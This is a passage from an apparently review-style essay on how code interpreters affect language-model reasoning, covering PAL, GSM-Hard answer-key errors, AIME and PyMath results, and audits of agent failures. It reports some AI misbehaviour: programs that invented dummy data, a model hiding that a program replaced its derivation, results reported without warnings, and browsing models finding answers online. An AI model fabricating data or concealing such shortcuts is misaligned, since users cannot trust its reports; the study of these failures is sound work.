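The two-factor formula turns these scores into a rough estimate of the model's own arithmetic. With PAL the second factor is close to 1, so the score stands for the chance of a correct formulation. Dividing the chain-of-thought score by it leaves the model's own chance of computing correctly:

P(computation right) ≈ chain-of-thought score ÷ PAL score

Dividing Codex's accuracy without an interpreter by its accuracy with one gives 65.6 ÷ 72.0, or about 91%, on GSM8K and 23.1 ÷ 61.2, or about 38%, on GSM-Hard. In Chen and colleagues' results on FinQA, the same ratio is 63% for Codex and 79% for GPT-4.

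These rates are for whole problems, and each problem may need several calculations, so a model that seems reliable on single calculations can still get 9% of problems wrong. If a typical problem needs four calculations and errors are independent, 91% accuracy per problem corresponds to about 98% per calculation, and 38% corresponds to about 78%.

The estimate assumes that Python computes without error, which is safe for problems of this kind. It also assumes that a wrong formulation doesn't produce the right number by luck. That seems uncommon, since Gao and colleagues read 25 programs that had given correct answers and found that all 25 were sound. The reference answers must also be right, which is true for about 99% of GSM8K but doubtful for GSM-Hard.

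The fourth assumption, that the model sets up a problem equally well in words and in code, is the weakest. For text-davinci-001, the division gives 26.5 ÷ 8.6, or 308%. A probability can't exceed 100%, and the result means that the model could not write the programs. Codex was much better at code, but its formulations in words and in code could still differ. *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (2023) describes chain of thought and PAL as having distinct strengths, and its method lets a model choose between their answers when they disagree. Such a method can raise accuracy only if each approach solves some problems that the other misses.

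The calculator experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. Chen and colleagues report GSM8K scores for Codex of 63.1 without an interpreter and 71.6 with one. If arithmetic errors cause the whole gap, the rate of correct computation is 88% (63.1/71.6). If instead the calculator, which raised the score to 65.4, caught every error, the rate is 96% (63.1/65.4). It probably missed some, so the true rate for that experiment may well lie between the two. If it is near 96%, most of the gain from the interpreter came from better formulations or from its ability to do things a calculator cannot, and only a small part came from correcting arithmetic.

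The broad conclusion for GSM-Hard holds even if the estimate is considerably off. If Codex had still computed 91% of the problems correctly, chain of thought would have scored about 56% (0.91 × 61.2%), but it scored 23%. Gao and colleagues also found near-identical workings in 16 of 25 pairs of problems, which also points to arithmetic as the main cause.

### Wrong and impossible answers in GSM-Hard

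PAL's score fell from 72.0% on GSM8K to 61.2% on GSM-Hard. Arithmetic errors don't explain the drop, because Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as exactly as single-digit ones. Either Codex wrote different programs for the problems with large numbers, or some of GSM-Hard's reference answers are wrong.

Gao and colleagues considered it too expensive to recalculate 1,319 answers by hand, so they used PAL's programs. For the roughly 71% of original problems that PAL had solved, they put the new number into its program and took the result as the new reference answer. For the others, they sampled up to 100 more programs per problem and used one that gave the right answer to the original. They worked out the remaining 50 problems themselves.

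The procedure assumes that a program with the right answer for the old numbers is also right for the new ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed, and it is least certain for the roughly 330 problems where PAL needed further attempts. With small numbers, a faulty program can give the right answer by accident, as when it adds 2 and 2 instead of multiplying them. If the first 2 becomes 5,000,000, that program gives 5,000,002 instead of 10,000,000. Gao and colleagues read 25 of the programs and found no faults, but that is too few to rule out such errors. At the 95% confidence level, up to 11% of all the programs could still be faulty.

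Liao and colleagues found such a case. In the problem, Alex, Stan and Adelwolfe have caught 780,786 Pokémon between them. Alex has 5 more than Stan, Stan has 13 fewer than four times as many as Adelwolfe, and the question asks for Stan's number. The total in the original was 339, and Stan had 147. The program behind the new reference answer is longer, but these lines decide the result:

```python
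total = 780786
stan = (4 * 339 - 33) / 9
print(stan)
```

The first line has the new total, but the second still uses the old one, so the program prints 147.0 and GSM-Hard lists 147 as correct. This is a silent value-grounding error in the answer key. A model that solves the equations correctly gets 347,012⅓, which the benchmark marks as wrong. That answer is also impossible, because the number of Pokémon must be whole.

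In another problem, Farmer Brown has 3,016,226 animals, all chickens or cows, with 70 legs in total. The reference program calculates −3,016,191 cows and therefore 6,032,417 chickens, about twice the total number of animals. The paper by Gao and colleagues contains a similar example in its comparison of written solutions. A rink has 75 bumper cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the task is to find how many are yellow.

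These two kinds of fault affect PAL differently. If the reference answer still depends on an old number, as in the Pokémon problem, a correct program is marked wrong, which could explain part of PAL's fall. An impossible question need not lower PAL's score, because a program that repeats the original calculation gives the same impossible number as the answer key. But it does penalise a model that checks whether its answer makes sense. Liao and colleagues trained a model to write text between its pieces of code. On the farm problem, the model wrote that a number of animals cannot be negative, gave no final answer and lost the point.

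In another case their model calculated that Lori must work 377,712.375 hours to afford a belt and a pair of shoes, and rounded this up to 377,713 because she could not work part of an hour, but the answer key has the fraction. Liao and colleagues blame cases like these for their model's low score on GSM-Hard, and they advise against using the set until someone corrects it. They had a reason to look for faults, since three of the four competing systems in their comparison scored higher than their model on GSM-Hard. One version of their model beat a competitor, ToRA-Code, on GSM8K by 74.5% to 72.6% but lost to it on GSM-Hard by 53.2% to 56.0%. Still, anyone can check the examples with a few lines of algebra. Liao and colleagues do not count the faulty answers, so their work cannot show how much of PAL's fall is due to the answer key.

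Some of the fall may come from errors in setting up the problem, because an unusual number can change how a model does this. In one question, a basket of green food costs $25, a basket of red food costs $18, and a customer buys three of each with $2 off every red basket. Codex, working in words, correctly subtracted 3 × 2 from the total. When the green basket cost $9,412,763, it subtracted 18 × 2, although nothing about the red baskets had changed. If large numbers have the same effect when a model writes programs, Python would carry out the wrong subtraction without reporting an error.

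The comparison between PAL and chain of thought still holds despite the faults in GSM-Hard, because a wrong reference answer usually causes both to be marked wrong. Codex also answered the impossible questions in its written solutions. For the bumper car problem, it set up the subtraction mechanically and answered −55,828,829, but the correct result is −46,593,607. The benchmark supports the conclusion that Codex calculated badly with large numbers, but it is a poor measure of how well a model understands a problem. A high score may partly come from giving impossible answers, such as a negative number of cars.

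### What short problems leave out

Nearly all the problems in these experiments fit in a paragraph, or in a small table with some text, and a person can solve them with a few lines of code. The necessary numbers are in the question. In ordinary data analysis, someone may first have to find the right file, work out what a column means or decide what to do about missing values. These steps belong to the first factor in the formula. Even on FinQA's tidier tables, GPT-4 with Python got 26% of the questions wrong.

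Each problem also has a single known answer, so a program could score every attempt automatically. This makes the comparisons precise but leaves out questions where two careful analysts could reach different results. A crash and a believable wrong number both score zero, although a user would notice the crash at once. Apart from the study in which Chen and colleagues sorted 198 failures by hand, the experiments provide little information about the kinds of error that remained. They also did not test how well people find mistakes in a program compared with a written solution, so PAL's higher accuracy is not evidence that its remaining errors are easier to find.

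The estimates of 91% and 38% apply to Codex in 2022, not to present models, although most of the leading models of 2025 still made errors in 20-digit sums without a tool. The PAL experiments also tested models that had learned the method only from a few examples in the prompt. Developers later trained models to decide when to write code and how to use the result.

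## Models trained to use an interpreter: what the tool still adds

In the PAL and Program of Thoughts experiments, the prompt determined when the model used Python, because every example solution in it was a program. A reasoning model with a code interpreter has to decide whether a problem needs code, what to run and what to do with the output. Developers now commonly teach this through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that succeeded.

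### Learning when to run code

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two stages of training. In the first, the model learns the format by imitating example solutions that alternate between words, code and the code's output. In the second, it writes its own solutions, running code and reading the output as it goes. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 if it does not.

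In a widely used version of this method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training software scores each attempt against the others:

score = (reward for this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the two correct attempts more likely, including any code, and everything in the other six less likely. If the two correct attempts used a program and the other six did the arithmetic in words, the model will be more likely to write a program for the next problem of that type,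 even though nobody has labelled which problems need code.

The reward depends only on the final answer. A faulty program that gives the right number by luck gets the same reward as a correct one, and so does a solution that no reader could follow. Training therefore improves formulations only to the extent that better ones lead to more right answers on the training problems.

*ReTool* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that could run code while reasoning. The model's responses became about 40% shorter, and it began to call code earlier in its solutions and correct its own programs. OpenAI (2025) also used reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini how and when to use tools.

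Payoungkhamdee's group trained three small open models with the ReTool method and tested them on competition problems. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 28.2% to 33.1% after the imitation stage and to 44.7% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B, which could already reason at length, went from 51.8% to 52.1% and then to 74.0%. The training also gave the models extensive practice in mathematics, so these gains are not due to the interpreter alone.

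Giving a model access to Python may not help at all if it hasn't been trained to use it. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of competition problems, first in words alone and then with a prompt to use Python. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 65.0% in words and 62.6% with Python, while the smaller one averaged 32.2% and 29.8%. Both drops are well within the margin of error, so they are weak evidence that Python hurt performance, but neither model showed a gain. ASTER-4B, which other researchers trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model to mix words and code, scored 73.8%.

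### AIME scores close to 100%

Comparing a trained model's scores with and without Python on the same test shows how much the interpreter adds. OpenAI has published both scores for two models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists scores of 88.9% for o3 and 92.7% for o4-mini on the 2025 problems without tools. With Python, o3 had scored 98.4% and o4-mini 99.5% at their launch in April. The gains of 9.5 and 6.8 points equal about three and two of the 30 problems, respectively.

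GPT-5, which followed in August, scored 94.6% without tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), so an interpreter could add at most 5.4 points. Because the possible gain shrinks as scores approach 100%, the share of errors removed is also a useful measure. Python removed about 86% of o3's errors and 93% of o4-mini's.

One reason Python works so well on the AIME is that a program can often try every possibility. A problem from 2026, which Hwang and colleagues use as an example, is to count the integers up to 100 that equal *a* + *b* + *ab* for two different positive integers *a* and *b*. A contestant without a computer might notice that *a* + *b* + *ab* + 1 = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1). The task is then to count the numbers from 2 to 101 that are a product of two different factors, both greater than 1. Of these 100 numbers, 26 are prime, and 4, 9, 25 and 49 can only be split into two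 equal factors, which leaves 70. With Python, no such insight is necessary:

```python
values = set()
for a in range(1, 101):
    for b in range(a + 1, 101):
        if a + b + a * b <= 100:
            values.add(a + b + a * b)
print(len(values))
```

The program also prints 70. Here the interpreter replaces a mathematical idea as well as the arithmetic, so the gain on the AIME reflects more than avoided miscalculations. OpenAI acknowledges that a computer makes the exam considerably easier and warns against comparing scores with tools to those of models without them. That warning is right for ranking models, but estimating what Python contributes requires comparing the same model with and without it.

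Scores this close to 100% also no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. OpenAI tested its two open models, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b, with tools on the 2025 AIME. The smaller one scored 98.7% and the larger one 97.9%, a difference of about a quarter of a problem. On a set of graduate-level science questions without tools, the larger model scored 80.1% and the smaller one 71.5%.

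### Harder problems leave more room

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, built a harder test, PyMath, from competition and olympiad problems. They used a language model to select problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient, so a model must also reason about the output. They ran seven commercial models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without the developers' own code interpreters. The table shows their results alongside OpenAI's two pairs of results for the AIME. The last column gives the net share of errors that disappeared with Python.

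| Model | Test | Without Python (%) | With Python (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | AIME 2025 | 88.9 | 98.4 | 9.5 | 86 |
| o4-mini | AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 6.8 | 93 |
| o4-mini | PyMath | 45.1 | 64.4 | 19.3 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | PyMath | 28.0 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | PyMath | 67.5 | 71.9 | 4.4 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | PyMath | 24.6 | 27.0 | 2.4 | 3 |
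| Gemini 2.0 Flash | PyMath | 24.3 | 25.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PyMath | 45.4 | 45.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PyMath | 30.0 | 28.7 | −1.3 | −2 |

The interpreter raised o4-mini's score by nearly three times as many points on PyMath as on the AIME, so its gain on the AIME was small partly because its score there was already near the maximum. GPT-5 had room to gain 32.5 points on PyMath and ran code on 73.7% of the problems, so neither a high starting score nor a lack of tool use explains why it gained only 4.4.

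The two-factor formula, applied as it was to Codex, suggests that without a tool o4-mini computed correctly on 70% (45.1 ÷ 64.4) of the problems it could set up, and GPT-5 on 94%. Computing here includes searches too long to write out, so these figures don't measure arithmetic accuracy alone. GPT-5 still seems to have needed the interpreter much less than o4-mini did, and most of its remaining mistakes were in setting problems up. Even with Python, it got 28% of the problems wrong.

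Four of the seven models gained less than 2.5 points or lost accuracy. A change of a point or two on 1,000 problems may be due to chance, so GPT-4.1-mini's drop does not prove that Python harmed it. Leaving out problems where Python would be useless should increase the gains, and leaving out those that a program can solve completely should reduce them. *ToolLibGen* (2025), which gives models libraries of ready-made functions for particular subjects, also found that program-aided reasoning did not always beat chain of thought. It attributes improvements to the useful knowledge built into a tool and concludes that running code is not enough by itself.

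FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians, left even more room for improvement in 2025. OpenAI reported scores of 26.3% for GPT-5 and 15.8% for o3, both with Python, but gave no scores without it for comparison. By September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. We can't tell from a single score how much running code contributed, and the 2025 pairs of scores with and without Python on other benchmarks still seem to be the clearest published by a leading developer.

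Scores "with tools" on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects, are easy to misread because the tools usually include web search. At its launch, o4-mini scored 14.28% without tools and 17.70% with Python and browsing. The extra 3.4 points could have come from calculations, from facts the model looked up, or from finding the answers themselves online. OpenAI found that a browsing model sometimes came across exact answers, so it blocked some websites, had another model check each attempt for signs of cheating, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong. These measures make the score fairer, but they don't separate the effect of Python from the effect of ordinary searching.

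### Doing the reasoning in code

A model with access to Python may use it for very little. Hwang and colleagues argue that models trained to mix words and code often finish the derivation in words and run a program only to confirm the answer. Sometimes a model describes an algorithm step by step and then repeats it as code. It may also miscalculate a number in words and type it into the next program as a constant. Python then uses the wrong value, which produces a silent value-grounding error. Hwang and colleagues give examples of these habits but no counts, so it is hard to judge how common each one is.

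Their alternative, ThinC, lets the model reason in words only once, at the start, to choose a strategy. Everything after that is code, output and more code until the final answer. To teach this format, they had a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, solve problems in the same style, with three examples in its prompt. They kept 12,200 solutions that reached the right answer, contained at least three pieces of code, ran without an error and used less than half of their text for the opening plan. They trained the two Qwen3 models on these solutions and then used reinforcement learning.

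Imitating the format made the models worse at first. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.1% on the five tests after this stage, compared with 62.6% when it was only prompted to use Python. Reinforcement learning then raised its average to 78.1%. The smaller model's average fell to 18.1% and then rose to 42.8%. The larger model's final score also exceeded the 75.2% of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a 235-billion-parameter model that reasoned only in words, although the margins of error overlap.

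ASTER-4B is the fairest comparison for ThinC because it started from the same model and had similar training, but still reasoned in words between pieces of code. ThinC scored about four points higher on average and ran code 6.1 times per problem, compared with 11.1 for ASTER-4B. Most of the advantage came from the AIME problems of 2024 and 2026. On the other three sets, the advantage was between 0.9 and 2.1 points, which is small for tests of this size. ThinC's format may well help, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that a small model benefits from training with an interpreter.

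Hwang and colleagues also report that 99.2% of ThinC's final answers were "grounded" in interpreter output, meaning that the answer appeared in the output of at least one piece of code. The figure was 88.4% for a model trained with ReTool and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent. This measure is weak evidence of where the model did its reasoning, because an answer that it worked out in words and then confirmed in Python would also count.

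An answer that appears in the interpreter's output can still be wrong. ThinC's average accuracy was 78.1%, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Fewer than 1% of all its answers were missing from the output, so at least a fifth of its answers must have been wrong numbers that Python printed. Hwang and colleagues describe the intermediate values as verified because they come from the interpreter, but that is true only of the calculation.

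Even the protection against copying errors is incomplete. According to the instructions for Qwen3.5-27B, each piece of code runs in a fresh Python process that keeps no earlier variables, so the model must define everything again and type in the values from previous results. If it copies a value incorrectly, Python will use the wrong number, as it would if the model had miscalculated in words.

ThinC recovered well when its code crashed. It still reached the correct answer in 64–69% of cases after one, two or three crashes in a row, though the rate dropped to 33.3% after five. ASTER-4B fell from 52.1% after one crash to 18.5% after five, and rStar2-Agent fell from 39.1% to 0%. The models crashed on different problems, so some of the difference between them may reflect how hard those problems were.

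### Habits of the stronger models

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked for behaviours that distinguish models skilled at using an interpreter. They gave three models of similar size tasks in mathematics, logic, ordering, planning and search, and had a fourth model label the behaviour in each response. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5% of the tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 36.2% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10.3%. All three often divided the problem into smaller goals, but Qwen3-8B was more likely to check intermediate results and work backwards from the goal. It also gave up a failed approach and tried another in 44% of its responses, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two.

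This comparison covers only three models, so it can't establish that the habits cause success. Qwen3-8B is also newer and trained for long reasoning, which could explain both the habits and the accuracy. Nor did checking guarantee a right answer. At least 96% of Qwen3-8B's responses included a check, but about a third of its answers were wrong. Nearly 30% of its responses must therefore have included a check and still been wrong.

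A better test is to teach the habits and see whether accuracy improves. Payoungkhamdee's group had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the example solutions to include more checking, backtracking, subgoals and working backwards, then repeated the ReTool training. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 49.5% with the rewritten examples and 44.7% with the originals. A version of Qwen2.5 built for programming averaged 52.8% with the rewritten examples and 51.6% with the originals. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three, the rewritten examples lowered the average from 74.0% to 65.6%.

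Qwen3-8B showed more of the intended habits after this training, so a failure to learn them doesn't explain the drop. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suggest that the rewritten examples interfered with a way of reasoning the model had already learned. Its responses became much shorter than before any of this training, and it used fewer words such as "wait", "let" and "check", which often appear when a model reconsiders a step. An earlier version of the model, without its later training, did benefit from the rewritten examples in the imitation stage, which fits this explanation.

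The words themselves have a less consistent effect. When a model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers replaced its stop signal with one of these words to make it continue. Adding "let" twice raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the mathematical tasks from 28.9% to 30.1%, but lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 32.9% to 30.0%. More reasoning before the code therefore does not always help, even within one family of models.

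### Right answers with weaker arguments

A program can find the right answer without showing why it is right. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the term "tool-induced myopia" for cases where a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute, for example by replacing a proof with a search through some of the cases. Suppose the question is whether *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. A program that tests 0 to 39 finds a prime every time, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The search for values of *a* + *b* + *ab* doesn't have this problem, because it covers every case. Using code for an exact calculation inside a complete argument doesn't count as myopia either.

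GPT-5 compared two solutions from the same model, one written with the interpreter and one without, both with correct final answers, and judged which contained fewer errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic. On average it picked the solution without the tool 52.4% of the time and the one with the tool 47.6%. The solutions with the tool also left out slightly more of the steps in a reference solution, 48.8% compared with 46.2%. A separate model that scores individual steps rated them lower, at 71.1% compared with 76.7%.

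These differences are modest. The paper's abstract reports that models without tools win up to 41.5% more often, which is a relative difference. It comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions without the tool won 58.6% of the comparisons and those with it 41.4%, a gap of 17.2 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini was also the only model whose accuracy fell when it had Python.

The pattern was different for the two models that gained most from the interpreter. The judge preferred the solutions written with the tool 58.6% of the time for Claude Opus 4 and 50.9% of the time for o4-mini. So a large gain in accuracy did not necessarily come with arguments the judge considered weaker, although both models did worse on the other two measures of reasoning.

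Those measures also have faults. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that a valid solution will appear to have skipped steps if it takes a different route from the reference. The step-scoring model gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0% and GPT-5 57.5% without tools, even though GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. The researchers attribute GPT-5's lower score to the difficulty such scoring models have with long, self-correcting solutions. The scores are therefore unreliable for comparing models, and perhaps also for comparing the same model with and without code.

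The judge found fewer arithmetic errors in solutions with the interpreter, but more errors of logic, assumption and strategy in nearly all cases. Reasoning also tended to look worse in solutions with more code runs. Running code may weaken reasoning, or a model may run more code when it can't find a good argument.

The researchers then read 70 solutions, ten from each model, and found myopia in 54.3% of them. They chose these from solutions that the automatic measures had flagged, starting with the ones that skipped the most steps, so the figure is not an estimate of how common myopia is. Weaker models often revealed it with phrases such as "systematic checks show". GPT-5 tended to substitute a program's result for a derivation without mentioning it, which makes the gap harder for a reader to notice.

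Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. Adding a sentence that told the model to treat code only as a source of hints lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to its 24.6% without Python. The judge preferred these solutions to the ordinary ones with Python 52.7% of the time. Training on pairs of solutions with the same result, one well argued and one dependent on code, worked better. Accuracy was 27.6%, and the judge preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time. But the step-scoring model rated the solutions from both remedies lower than the ordinary ones with Python.

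Hwang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, since ThinC moves almost all the reasoning from words into code. Its higher accuracy is a good argument for that approach when someone needs only a number. A reader who wants to know why the number is right may need the derivation that ThinC leaves out, because rerunning a search shows what it found but not whether it covered every case. Code comments can supply part of that explanation. Hwang and colleagues did not test how well people could follow ThinC's programs, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did not test a model trained to reason this way.

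## Failure audits: what kinds of mistake remain when code is executed

An accuracy score measures how often a system is wrong, but not why. Several groups have therefore collected failures from systems that run code and sorted them by cause. Most of these audits cover no more than a few hundred failures, and each uses its own categories.

### Wrong values and wrong logic in company accounts

The earliest audit is in the 2022 work on Program of Thoughts, for which Chen and colleagues read 198 of Codex's failures on the TAT-QA financial questions that require a calculation. Only a variable's value was wrong in 47% of them, only the logic was wrong in 33%, and both were wrong in 15%. They judged the other 5%, about ten answers, to be correct after all. Excluding those, about 65% of the failures involved a wrong value.

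Such an error is hard to see in the program. Suppose a table lists a company's revenue with the newest year first, as many accounts do, and the model assumes that the oldest comes first:

```python
revenue_2018 = 4120
revenue_2019 = 3870
growth = (revenue_2019 - revenue_2018) / revenue_2018
print(growth)
```

The program prints about −0.061, a fall of 6.1%, but revenue rose by 6.5%. The formula is right and the variable names are clear, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the values against the table. A logic error, such as dividing by the wrong year's revenue, would be visible in the program's third line. Writing the solution as a program therefore exposes logic errors better than value-grounding errors, which were more common.

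The prompt format may have contributed. Chen and colleagues turned each table into plain text with vertical bars between the columns, so the model had to match each number to its heading. Their audit has no category for programs that crashed, so it does not measure how many of the failures came from programs that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer.

### Finding the right file

In TAT-QA, the necessary table is already in the prompt. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests data-analysis agents on tasks where they must first find the data. These agents are models that work through files over many steps by writing and running code. Each of the 1,009 tasks puts the agent in a file system with an average of 980 files and gives it only a question, such as which five genres are most common among TV shows and how many shows each has.

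The files come from Kaggle, a site where people share datasets and analyses of them. Zhang and colleagues grouped datasets that people had used together, so an agent typically finds many files on similar topics. They took the correct answers from published analyses and reran the calculations to confirm them. They also had language models rewrite the questions to make them harder, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

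Using the same agent software, GPT-5.5 answered 59.7% of the questions correctly and Kimi-K2.6, an open model, answered 43.8%. Zhang and colleagues sorted a random sample of the failures by cause, by hand. They give the sample size as 200, which, judging by the decimals in their results, probably means about 200 for each model. The table shows each cause as a share of the model's failures and as a share of all tasks, which is the first share multiplied by the model's failure rate. The shares for misunderstandings are what remains after subtracting the other three causes.

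| Cause of failure | GPT-5.5, share of failures (%) | GPT-5.5, share of all tasks (%) | Kimi-K2.6, share of failures (%) | Kimi-K2.6, share of all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty analysis code | 44.0 | 17.7 | 34.7 | 19.5 |
| Wrong data found | 33.0 | 13.3 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| Question or data misunderstood | 16.5 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| Execution error, such as a crash or timeout | 6.5 | 2.6 | 12.6 | 7.1 |

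Zhang and colleagues conclude that weaker models fail more often at finding the data, while stronger models "shift more of their errors toward analytical reasoning and code formulation". The shares of each model's errors fit this description, but GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 wrote faulty analysis code on an estimated 17.7% and 19.5% of tasks, and the samples are too small to distinguish these rates. Faulty analysis made up a larger share of GPT-5.5's errors because it found the right data more often and had fewer execution errors.

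Kimi-K2.6 also had fewer opportunities to fail at the analysis, because it more often failed earlier by opening the wrong file. Excluding tasks where the agent found the wrong data, faulty code caused Kimi-K2.6 to fail about 25% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 20%. GPT-5.5 may therefore be better at analysis too, but its advantage in finding data is clearer.

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly how much finding the data matters by giving agents the location of the right files. They used 119 harder tasks, each needing at least two files and a program of more than 30 lines. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 68.9%, which removed about 44% of its failures. This evidence is stronger than sorting failures by cause because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about why a run failed. On the remaining 31% of tasks, the agent had the right files and still got the wrong answer.

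Most of the failures in the table probably gave no warning. If an agent counts genres in the wrong catalogue of TV shows, the code still runs without an error and returns five genres with believable numbers. Some agents may have expressed doubt in their replies, but the four categories do not record this.

### Simulations that finish with a wrong result

In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe Paimon, a system in which several agents write and run scripts for software that simulates how atoms move. They sorted errors by whether a user would notice them. Loud errors include crashes and obviously impossible results, while silent errors are ones a user would miss. A third category, benign errors, covers small departures from the instructions that leave the result valid.

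The same setting can cause a harmless mistake, a hidden one or a crash. A simulation advances in short time steps, and in one example the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds (2 millionths of a billionth of a second). Steps of 1 femtosecond make the simulation slower but do no harm. With steps of 3, it runs to the end but gives wrong results. With steps of 10 it crashes, so the largest mistake is the easiest to notice.

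Park and colleagues had Paimon calculate how quickly lithium ions spread through a liquid used in batteries. Human experts graded 30 complete runs and found no errors in 22, benign errors in four, silent errors in four and loud errors in none. The researchers then gave all the tools and instructions to a single agent, which passed in 17 of 30 runs, made silent errors in 12 and made a loud error in one. Across both versions, 16 of the 17 serious errors were silent. All 60 runs were of one task, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere.

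Whether an error is silent can also depend on the final reply. Paimon had instructions to extend a simulation if a straight line fitted the ions' movement too poorly. In seven runs the fit was slightly too poor. Paimon extended the simulation in three of these and reported the unfinished result with a warning in another three, which the experts counted as benign. In the seventh run it reported the unfinished result without a warning, which they counted as silent.

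A silent error can also recur in nearly every attempt. In a separate test, an agent wrote 100 scripts to measure how far lithium ions travel, and 99 of them misused the same option. The option subtracts the average motion of the selected atoms, in this case the lithium ions, but the scripts needed to subtract the motion of the whole system. The instructions mentioned removing the system's overall motion, which probably made the option look right. Taking the most common result from many scripts would have selected the wrong answer. When another model marked the relevant passages in the software's manual, 66 of 100 scripts passed.

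Comparing a result with published values may not reveal the problem either. Park and colleagues ran a version of the lithium test in which they supplied the output of the slow simulations in advance. Before they added a review step, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage failed that stage even though they reported a value within a factor of two of the correct one.

### Data that the program made up

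Some programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to analyse particle physics data made up the data instead. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's code on three stages of a Higgs boson analysis, with 219 attempts at each stage, and compared the output with a reference solution. Of the 657 attempts, 175 failed. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read the logs and assigned each failure to one cause.

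Twenty-three attempts, or 3.5% of the total, failed mainly because the code created dummy data. Another 41 failed because all the weights, which determine how much each recorded event counts, were zero. A further 28 had what the researchers call semantic errors, where the model misreads the instructions and writes code that runs but does the wrong thing. These three causes account for 53% of the failures, and none of them necessarily stops a program. Most of the other failures involved missing files or incorrect function calls, which usually do stop it.

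A program that cannot find its input file normally stops with an error. If it generates placeholder numbers instead, it continues, and each later step may compute correctly from data that nobody measured. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues could detect this because they already knew the right output for every stage. Someone analysing new data would not have those outputs to compare against and would need to notice the invented numbers in the code.

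The agents could also try to correct their code up to five times, using any error message as a guide. These retries remove many of the errors that produce a message before an audit begins, so silent errors make up a larger share of what is left, even if their number has not changed. A high share of silent errors can therefore mean that the retries work well.

### Audits that count only crashes

Some audits count only the errors that an interpreter reports. *NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and runs code to analyse brain recordings, for example to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Of 325 attempts to run a program, 25 failed, giving a "code-level success rate" of 92.3%. About 17 failures came from mistakes in the code, such as wrong variable names or mismatched label formats. The other eight came from trying to load a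 library that the sandbox did not allow. The count excludes programs that exceeded the five-minute limit, which the researchers examine separately.

Liu and colleagues note that these failures appear as explicit errors rather than silently incorrect results. This is because they counted any program that ran to the end as a success, whatever it calculated. A program that assigned each patient's diagnosis to the next patient in the list would still train a classifier, print its accuracy and count as one of the 300 successes.

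Low accuracy would not prove that something had gone wrong, because the task is hard. The complete system averaged 60.6% accuracy when sorting people into three groups: Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy. Measuring silent errors would require reading the programs or comparing their intermediate results with a trusted analysis. Liu and colleagues plan to add an agent that checks whether labels line up with the data, which would catch some of these errors.

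Other audits indicate how much a count of crashes can miss. GPT-5.5 had execution errors on about 2.6% of the CODA-BENCH tasks, so counting only those errors would put its success rate at about 97%, but it answered only 59.7% of the questions correctly. In Park and colleagues' test of lithium ions, the only loud error was an impossible value from a wrong unit conversion. Apparently none of the 60 runs crashed, although 16 had silent errors.

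### Larger shares without new errors

In these audits, most of the remaining failures are formulation errors, many of which produce no error message. Formulation errors can make up a larger share of failures without becoming more numerous, so their larger share does not show that running code moves errors from the arithmetic into the program.

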